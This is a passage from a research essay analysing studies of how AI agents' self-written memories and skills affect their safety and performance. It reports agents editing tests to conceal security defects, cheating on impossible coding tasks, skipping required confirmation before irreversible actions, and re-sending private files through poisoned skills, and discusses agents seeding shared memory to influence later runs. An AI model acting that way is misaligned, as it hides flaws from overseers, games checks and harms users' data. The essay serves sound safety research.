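The lessons' content may matter little in both studies. If a block of symbols under the same heading can help an agent complete a harmless task, it may also help the agent complete a harmful one. In that case, the memory section and its instructions would be making the agent more likely to act, and a developer could reduce this effect by rewriting a few sentences.

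Another possibility is that refusals are more sensitive to a lesson's content than task success is. To find a hidden setting on a website, an agent needs specific information, which a vague lesson may not provide. But when a model is close to refusing, slight encouragement in either direction may change its decision.

The experiment with stored refusals supports this second explanation. Records of refusals and records of completed harmful tasks went into the same library and reached the agent in the same way, but they had opposite effects on safety, so the agent must have responded to something in the text. It may take little more from its lessons than a rough signal about whether to go ahead, which would be consistent with the faithfulness results. It is still unclear how much of the original decline came from the harmless lessons and how much from the words around them.

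Measurements of the models' internals are inconclusive. In the safety study, the lessons had high attribution scores in every layer of Qwen3-32B, whereas the faithfulness study found low scores for lessons in other Qwen3 models. But the two studies used very different prompts, and those in the safety study contained no trajectories or record of the current attempt that could draw attribution away from the lessons. A high score also doesn't show whether the advice or its heading had the effect.

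The wording around stored experience seems to matter. Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent that its memories were for reference only and that it had to make an independent decision. Its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, recovering a little over a quarter of the earlier drop. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) later assessed newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* and concluded that such reminders give only superficial protection. One might expect reminders to have a larger effect if framing were the whole cause, but neither result rules that out, because the reminder was added to a prompt that still contained the memory section.

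### Taking the memory away

Deleting the library restores the model its developer trained, so the useful question is how much of the unsafe behaviour goes with it.

Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases by hand in which an agent had previously been rewarded for a bad shortcut. In one, a medical agent had received good ratings for reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing. When a user then reported being shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same advice. The seven models tested, which included GPT-5, responded unsafely in 71.8 per cent of cases on average with memory and in none without it.

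These histories show how strongly misleading experience can affect capable models, but not how often an agent would collect such experience by itself, since the researchers wrote them to mislead. Qwen2.5-72B built its own history in a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, and its safety was stable until about the sixtieth. Shortly before that, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then seems to have learned that refunds lead to good ratings. This was one run with ten test questions, so the timing may not mean much, but a single well-rewarded mistake is a more plausible trigger for the change than a slow build-up.

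Removing memory helped less in some of the tests in *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark gives models a mix of correct and misleading memories, and some versions add feedback from a simulated user who rewards risky shortcuts. Some tasks ask for advice on subjects such as health, money and privacy. For example, a memory of coffee relieving a migraine might lead an agent to recommend coffee without a medical warning. The other tasks require tools, such as email, and their misleading memories describe past workflows that seemed successful but leaked private information or skipped a check.

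On the first round of advice questions, Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers 85.2 per cent of the time with the misleading memories and 50.5 per cent without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 67.0 per cent of the time with them and 27.3 per cent without. The memories caused a large share of these failures, though many answers were unsafe even without them.

On the tool tasks, removing memory made almost no difference. Qwen3-32B's failure rate in the first round was 77.1 per cent with memory and 78.3 per cent without it. The tools returned sensitive or misleading information, which was evidently enough to cause most of the failures. Without memory, the failure rate still rose to 89.2 per cent by the third round. Each round used new requests, so a rising rate in this benchmark is not by itself evidence that bad memories are accumulating.

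Xie and colleagues also tried a less drastic remedy than deletion, giving agents a tool for correcting memories and, for the advice questions, a web search. Gemini's rate of unsafe answers fell from 67.0 to 19.0 per cent in the first round, below its rate without memory. The search probably accounts for part of the drop, since it would also have helped an agent without memory.

Skills can also carry harmful behavior into later tasks. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, alternated malicious tasks with harmless ones and let agents write skills from both. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, the agent is asked only for the standard setup, and it sends the files again.

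All 21 combinations of agent software and skill-writing method produced unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the agents repeated the harm on harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers had checked that an agent without the skill library handled those tasks safely. In tests of a safeguard, agents without the safeguard retrieved an unsafe skill on 35.3 per cent of the new tasks and caused harm on 21.3 per cent. If all of that harm came from the unsafe skills, the agents followed about three in five of the unsafe skills they retrieved.

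All the agents ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. An attacker had written half of the learning tasks, so the experiment falls outside the skeptical thesis, which concerns lessons from ordinary tasks. It is still a reason for caution about relying on trained refusals to catch bad advice later, because by then the request looks harmless and the harmful action is only one step in a useful procedure.

### Notes from legitimate work

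*The Memory Trap* comes closest to testing whether an agent's own harmless lessons can undermine its trained values. In one experiment, an agent repaired outdated software tests. The program was correct and the agent couldn't edit it, so the right fix was to update the test. After ten such repairs, the agent's notes often contained a rule like "when a test disagrees, update the test".

The researchers then tried the reverse situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the program had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agent should have left the failing test alone and reported the problem. The table shows how often the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer detected the defect.

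| Model | No memory | Transcripts of the repairs | Self-written note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.0% | 44.7% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 9.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 41.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The notes had much more influence than the raw record, the opposite of what the faithfulness study found, probably because the transcripts preserved the evidence that the old tests were out of date, while the notes reduced the repairs to a rule. Badly written lessons about grids and shopping had already shown the effect of leaving out a condition. Here such an omission affects whether an agent hides a security defect, and most of the models didn't restore the condition from their training. *SEABench* (2026) reports safety failures in 89 of its 240 tests of self-updated memory, often because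 an update had lost the information about when or where a memory applied.

The notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass the tests only by violating the specification, which the prompt discourages. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29 per cent of runs without memory and 74 per cent with its notes. Fable 5's rate rose only from 18 to 19 per cent.

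These figures also partly reflect ability, because the researchers stopped each run after 300 messages and counted the stopped runs as honest. Among the runs that finished, Opus 4.7 cheated 88 per cent of the time without notes and 95 per cent with them, so most of its overall rise of 19 points came from finishing more often. Fable 5's cheating rose from 22 to 34 per cent among finished runs, an increase that doesn't show in the overall figure. Opus 4.8 went from 60 to 95 per cent, a large increase on either measure.

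In another experiment, a user told the agent during minor clean-up jobs not to keep asking for confirmation, and the agent saved this as a note. It later faced simulated high-stakes tasks with a system prompt that told it to be careful with irreversible actions. With its note, Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in about 80 per cent of cases despite this instruction, compared with less than 1 per cent without memory. The note affected everyday tasks as much as coding, so its effect extended well beyond the clean-up jobs. Fable 5 acted unsafely in only about 5 per cent of cases.

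Fable 5's results also help to separate the effect of trained values from a failure to use memory. In a further test, users described being harmed by feedback that was too gentle, and the models made notes about giving rigorous criticism. Fable 5 then claimed to find flaws in 54 per cent of sound arguments, up from no more than 4 per cent. It clearly acted on its notes when they led to unfair criticism, but mostly didn't when they led towards an irreversible mistake or a hidden defect, which is what one would expect if its training limited what the notes could do. Part of its good result on hidden defects came from an additional safety filter, which ended many of the sessions with broken safeguards. When the researchers left out those sessions, the model still hid only 8.7 per cent of the defects.

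These results don't refute the narrow form of the skeptical thesis, because the notes were always in the prompt, whereas a similarity search might not retrieve a note about deleting old files when the task is a payment run. That possibility is less reassuring for the test repairs, since every task of that kind begins with the same complaint about a failing test, and a search would probably retrieve the old lesson. The test-repair figures are also uncertain, because each model's result is based on only six sequences of notes.

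### Lessons that openly recommend a bad value

None of these experiments tests whether a stored lesson that recommends deceiving people or gaining power leads a 2026 model to do so on unrelated tasks. A limited search found no published test of this kind, so the scenario that worries Mallen most remains almost untested.

Existing results don't allow a confident prediction of whether trained refusals will block bad lessons. "Update the test when it disagrees" sounds like ordinary good practice, so a model has little reason to question it. "Hide mistakes from the user" is obviously bad advice, and a model with strong trained refusals might reject it. In that case, openly bad lessons would be less dangerous than reasonable-sounding ones that no longer state when they apply. But a model might also treat its own notes as conclusions it has already thought through, and examine them less closely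 than a stranger's request.

A direct test could compare the lesson "report mistakes to the user immediately" with its opposite, "leave mistakes out of the report", and with symbols placed under the same heading. The agent would retrieve one of the three before tasks unlike the one that supposedly produced the lesson, and researchers would count how often it concealed a mistake. Comparing the symbols with an empty library would measure the effect of having a memory section at all.

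## Whether a lesson's influence builds up over successive rounds

A lesson can change what an agent does today and have no effect a month later, but the safety argument depends on the effects of many lessons building on one another.

### Three kinds of accumulation

"Accumulation" can refer to three processes. The library can grow as the agent stores more items. The prompt can grow, so that the agent reads more of its own advice before each task. Lessons can also shape the attempts from which the agent writes its next lessons.

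The online shop's customer-service agent could show one of these without the others. It might store 900 lessons in a year and still read only three before each chat. Or its developer might load thirty lessons into every prompt and never let the agent write another. Feedback would occur only if the agent's lesson against mentioning refund deadlines led to an evasive chat, and the agent then wrote another evasive lesson from that chat.

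With top-k retrieval, a growing library doesn't lengthen the prompt or make the agent read the average lesson more often. If an agent retrieves k items and stores m new ones for each task, after T tasks it has made kT retrievals from a library of about mT items. That is about k/m retrievals per item, regardless of T. By default, ReasoningBank retrieves one past task's set of lessons and stores one new set for each task, so the agent reads each set about once on average.

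In *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write code to control robots, the most-used tenth of skills accounted for 40 to 68 per cent of all uses, and the agents never used most of the skills in their libraries. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a test of web agents on websites that change, warns against drawing strong conclusions from library size, which mainly reflects how much a method collects.

A larger library can reduce the variety of advice in the prompt. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe this problem in a memory system that IBM uses in its products. For example, five tasks may each teach the agent that an app returns results in pages, and the five versions of that lesson take up places that different advice could have filled.

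Deliberately lengthening the prompt sometimes helps. Jayaram's team condensed an agent's lessons into guidelines and tested different numbers of them on 168 AppWorld tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8 per cent with no guidelines, 85.7 with 47 guidelines and 89.3 with all 191. The weaker gpt-oss-120b rose from 39.9 per cent with none to 51.2 with all 199 of its guidelines, but reached 55.4 with a subset of about 29. The team chose that subset by its score on the same tasks, so part of its advantage may be luck.

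The agents wrote no new guidelines during these tests, and the advice covered things like reading every page of results. The experiment therefore shows that a longer list can improve an agent's work, but it doesn't test whether one lesson leads to another or whether the list gives the agent a common aim.

### How errors spread through stored records

The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which an agent's decisions determine what it stores, which then shapes its later decisions. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this loop in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another predicted a car's path over the next three seconds, and the third identified types of attack from network data. All three stored raw experience rather than lessons.

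The main finding is what the paper calls the experience-following property. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output. For the hospital agent, the researchers measured the similarity of tasks by the cosine between their embeddings, and the similarity of outputs with a tool for detecting copied code. For the driving agent, they used

output similarity = exp(−‖v₁ − v₂‖²),

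where v₁ and v₂ are two paths. Identical paths score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the paths move apart. (The paper's appendix names the correct path as one of the two, which would make this a measure of accuracy. That is probably a slip, because the driving agent that stored everything had high similarity scores and low success.)

The correlation doesn't prove that agents copy their records. Similar tasks often have similar answers, so an agent that ignored its library would show some of the same pattern. The charts also plot running averages over the whole sequence of tasks, so two quantities that both rise as the library fills will look closely related even if neither affects the other.

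Two further tests do show a causal effect. When Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the driving agent's initial records, its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. They also reran each version of the experiment with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the agent's outputs with correct ones. In every version, the agent initially did better with the correct outputs, so errors in the records were causing errors in new attempts. They call this error propagation.

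When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that a language model approved, its performance fell further behind that of the error-free version as the run went on. This is the best evidence in the paper that errors build up, but there is a simpler possible explanation. The initial records were all correct, and the agent's own flawed records gradually outnumbered them, which would widen the gap for a while even if no error ever produced another. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to check whether attempts that followed a flawed record themselves caused further errors.

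How far errors spread depended heavily on what the agent stored. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent added to its library | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Only attempts that were correct | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

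Two of the three agents did worse when they stored every attempt than when they stored nothing, but all three improved when they stored only correct attempts. The researchers identified the correct attempts by using the known answers in place of a human reviewer, and a deployed agent would not usually have those answers.

Adding many wrong attempts to a library doesn't necessarily make an agent worse. In the hospital agent's test with a language model as judge, the judge was the agent's own signal that it had finished, and 1,781 of 2,392 attempts were added. Only about 750 attempts were correct, so more than half of the additions must have been wrong. The agent still did almost twice as well as with its initial library, perhaps because the finished attempts at least contained code that ran.

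Deleting records also gave mixed results. One rule removed records the agent had rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks. It cut the hospital agent's library of correct attempts from 1,012 records to 302, but accuracy stayed at 39 per cent, which suggests that most of the library had little effect on the agent's success.

Another rule removed records that the agent had used at least five times with poor results. Some of these came from tasks that looked similar but needed a different answer. When the researchers judged results against the known answers, the rule raised accuracy from 38.9 to 42.7 per cent for hospital records and from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent for network attacks. When a language model judged the results, the rule lowered accuracy for network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent. In the version published in 2026, Xiong and colleagues describe the results of later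 tasks as free quality labels for stored records, but these labels are useful only if the agent can tell which of those tasks it got right.

All of this concerns raw experience, which agents seem to follow more closely than lessons. Also, the errors were wrong answers and inaccurate paths, and copying a bad path is not the same as acquiring an aim.

### From lesson to trajectory to new lesson

*More Memory, Worse Agents* examines the same question for lessons. An agent reads a faulty lesson, acts on it and stores the trajectory. Later it writes a new lesson from that trajectory that repeats the mistake. The paper calls this error reproduction, to distinguish it from retrieving the faulty lesson again. If error reproduction happens often, deleting a bad lesson won't be enough, because the trajectories it influenced will still be in the library, along with any lessons written from them.

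The experiment tested Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the agent's memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the final success rate was 53.5 per cent with stored trajectories, 49.0 with stored lessons and 49.3 with both.

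Despite the paper's title, the agent with stored lessons beat the plain agent, which averaged about 41 per cent, in all nine combinations. Scores also did not generally decline from round to round, as they might have if errors multiplied. But Llama got worse in later rounds when it had both trajectories and lessons, especially on ScienceWorld, where it finished at 7.2 per cent compared with 9.4 for the plain agent. Qwen's results with lessons on WebShop went up and down.

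A design the paper calls Anti-Persistence had the highest average, 59.9 per cent. It stores only trajectories and their outcomes. When a task arrives, the agent either reads relevant trajectories directly or uses them to write advice that it discards afterwards. The researchers compared this with a version that kept the advice for later tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Advice discarded | Advice stored |
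|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Storing the advice clearly hurt Llama's performance, which on ALFWorld was slightly worse than with no memory at all. But this comparison provides little evidence about error reproduction, because even advice that is later discarded shapes the trajectory, which stays in the library and can inform later advice. If this indirect effect caused most of the harm, the version that discards its advice should have been harmed too.

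Another result in the paper suggests that direct reuse is the problem. GPT-5.5 screened a set of skills, and the researchers added the approved ones to Anti-Persistence as a layer that the agent couldn't change. Success on WebShop fell from 56 to 44 per cent. The skills in that layer couldn't have led to new stored skills there, so stored advice can do harm without generating more stored advice. However, the figures have no estimates of uncertainty, and the same screening had raised success from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent for an agent that relied on stored lessons.

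### The evidence for inherited errors

The paper's direct evidence for reproduction is an audit of which lessons descended from which. The researchers recorded the lessons in the prompt during each attempt and counted them as parents of any new lesson the agent later wrote from that attempt. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate was at least 5 points lower on test tasks that retrieved it than on those that didn't.

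In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged parent were more likely to be flagged themselves. The largest difference was 55 points, for Llama on ALFWorld. The paper stresses that this association doesn't establish a causal effect.

Task difficulty alone could make both a lesson and its descendant look harmful, even if neither contained a mistake. If heating food were harder than other household tasks, for example, a good lesson about microwaves would be retrieved mainly for heating tasks, which the agent often fails, so the audit would flag it. A new lesson written from one of those attempts would probably also concern heating and be flagged for the same reason.

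The audit could also flag lessons by chance, because it judged a lesson on as few as three test tasks that had retrieved it. The paper doesn't give the number of lessons in each group or explain how the error bars on its chart were calculated. Two lessons could also both be flagged without sharing any content, for example if one is wrong about microwaves and the other about fridges.

An experiment could answer this question by planting a lesson with a recognisable mistake in some libraries and a correct version in others. After one round, the researchers would delete the planted lessons, then count how often the mistake appeared in new lessons over the next nine rounds. If it appeared more often in the libraries that had held the mistake, the excess would have come through the trajectories.

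### An illustrative model of copying

A simple model, invented here for illustration, helps to show what sustained growth would require. Let C be the expected number of copies that a lesson leaves in the library over its lifetime:

C = n × s × e × a

Here n is the number of times the agent retrieves the lesson. The chance that the lesson affects the attempt is s, the chance that the agent then extracts it again from the trajectory is e, and the chance that the system stores the new copy is a. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened.

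Suppose the agent retrieves the lesson 20 times, with s = 0.3, e = 0.2 and a = 0.5. Then

C = 20 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

Each copy leaves 0.6 further copies on average, so a lesson produces about 1.5 copies in total before it disappears. A modest change in one factor can make it spread instead. If the chance of extraction doubles to 0.4, C becomes 1.2 and the expected number of copies grows by a fifth in each generation, reaching about six after ten generations.

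Even with C at 1.2, the line from a single lesson dies out about two times in three if the 20 retrievals are independent, because chance can end it in the first few generations. In a library with hundreds of such lessons, many would still spread.

Growth can't continue for long at the same rate, because copies compete for the same places in the prompt. Suppose that tasks about refunds provide 200 retrievals per generation. Ten copies could have 20 each, but with twelve copies each gets about 17, and C falls to

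(200 / 12) × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.

The number of copies then levels off at twelve. By then the lesson dominates the agent's advice on refunds, but it hasn't reached contract summaries or travel bookings. To spread further, a copy would have to lose the words that tie it to refunds, which sometimes happens when a model rewrites a lesson. The agent could then retrieve that copy for other tasks, and the number of copies could grow again.

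An agent can repeat a lesson without copying it. Jayaram's team extracted 290 lessons from one batch of 147 attempts, before any of the resulting guidelines existed. The lessons became 191 guidelines, of which 144 came from a single lesson each and 47 combined the other 146. About half of the lessons therefore had at least one near-duplicate. The agent could not have copied these from the guidelines, and had instead learned the same thing from different tasks.

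Measuring C requires subtracting this rediscovery. In the first version of the example, a retrieval leads to a stored copy 3 per cent of the time. If an agent without the lesson would have written it after 2 per cent of the same tasks, only 1 percentage point is due to copying, and C drops from 0.6 to 0.2.

### Which factors researchers have measured

The average number of retrievals is the easiest factor to estimate. The hospital agent retrieved four records for each of 2,392 tasks and finished with 1,012 records when it stored only correct attempts, or about nine retrievals per record. The average was below two for the driving agent and is about one for ReasoningBank. Because ReasoningBank also stores everything it writes, C for an average lesson is roughly s × e, which can't exceed 1. Under those settings, a lesson can spread only if the agent retrieves it more often than most others.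 Skill use in SEAR shows that this is possible, since the top tenth of skills were used four to seven times as often as the average.

Agents can also retrieve skills that came from other tasks. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) followed an agent that operated the image editor GIMP through 35 rounds, and 43.3 per cent of its recorded look-ups fetched such a skill. The paper cautions that these records don't show how much the skill influenced what the agent did next.

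Some evidence suggests that how often stored text shapes an attempt varies with the kind of text. In SEAR, Anthropic's Opus wrote control programs with and without a library of inherited memories. Between 83 and 93 per cent of the programs written with the library contained names from those memories that were absent from the matching programs written without it. These names are technical details, which an agent may adopt more readily than general advice. The faithfulness experiments suggest a much lower rate for many ordinary lessons, while the experiments on misleading notes suggest a high rate for some.

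How likely an attempt is to be stored depends on the system's rules. Judging by the sizes of their libraries, Xiong's three agents kept 38 to 63 per cent of attempts when they stored only correct ones, and 49 to 82 per cent when a language model decided which to store. These rates cover all attempts, and those shaped by a particular lesson could be stored more or less often.

None of these studies measured the chance that an agent will extract the same lesson again from an attempt that lesson influenced. The audit in *More Memory, Worse Agents* comes closest, but it compares flags, not content, and includes only lessons already stored. Without this factor, nobody can say whether C is usually above or below 1.

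The missing factor in Mallen's argument could be close to 1, because an agent trying to influence later runs can write its advice directly into a shared memory, and no model has to infer it from a trajectory. The experiments on ordinary lessons don't cover this deliberate copying.

### What selection by success would favour

If some lessons do multiply, their effect on the agent depends on which ones. Most systems that select lessons do so by task success, which seems likely to favour advice that fits particular tasks. For example, a lesson about refund chats is kept if refund chats go well, whether or not it is consistent with the lessons about deliveries.

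Jayaram's results offer some support for the idea that much useful advice is local. Adding the 144 guidelines that each came from a single lesson to the 47 more common ones raised DeepSeek's success rate by 3.6 points. That is only about six tasks, just above what the team treats as noise. An aim such as gaining influence over the company wouldn't make refund chats go better, so selection by success wouldn't favor it.

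If the same flawed judge scores every task, it can favour the same habit in all of them. The hospital agent's filter accepted attempts that the agent itself considered finished, which favours records of confidently finishing over records of admitting a problem. A judge that scores short chats higher would reward evasiveness about refunds, deliveries and warranties. The resulting lessons would share a tendency even though none included it as a goal. This seems the most plausible way for selection to produce something like a disposition from ordinary work.

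Some scoring rules also favour breadth directly. *More Memory, Worse Agents* tested a maintenance method called AutoRefine, which regularly deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of the skills that have been in at least three prompts. Leaving out a tiny constant, the score is

score = (successes / uses) × log(1 + uses).

The rule credits a skill with any success that occurs while it is in the prompt, whether or not it helped. A skill present for 100 tasks, 60 of them successful, scores about 50 per cent higher than one present for five tasks, all successful. A broad skill that has no effect could therefore be kept longer than a narrow, useful one.

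IBM's system can also put any guideline supported by at least three lessons into every prompt, so that it no longer has to be retrieved. One such guideline was to keep fetching pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the app's default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without memory. Jayaram and colleagues point out that the number of lessons behind a guideline measures how often the agent reached a conclusion, which can still be wrong.

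That mistake could have become common without being copied, because the same model wrote all the lessons and could misunderstand several tasks in the same way. Likewise, a model with a slight tendency to please its judge might write many lessons that encourage doing so. Deleting those lessons would help only until the model wrote similar ones again.

Selecting lessons more carefully can prevent some of this. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad, vague lessons did the most harm on cases just outside their proper scope. Errors built up as the agent added lessons one after another, especially when a lesson only had to improve the task it came from to be kept. The paper's remedy is to test each lesson on borderline and older cases before keeping it. In *Closing the Feedback Loop* (2026), the same stored experience lowered a financial forecasting agent's accuracy by 4.9 points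 when there was no process for reviewing the experience against results, and raised accuracy by 5.3 points when there was.

These checks still measure only how well the agent does its tasks. A lesson to not report mistakes might pass all of them, since the work would be no worse and the customer would have less to complain about. Catching such a lesson would require an honesty test before the system stores it.
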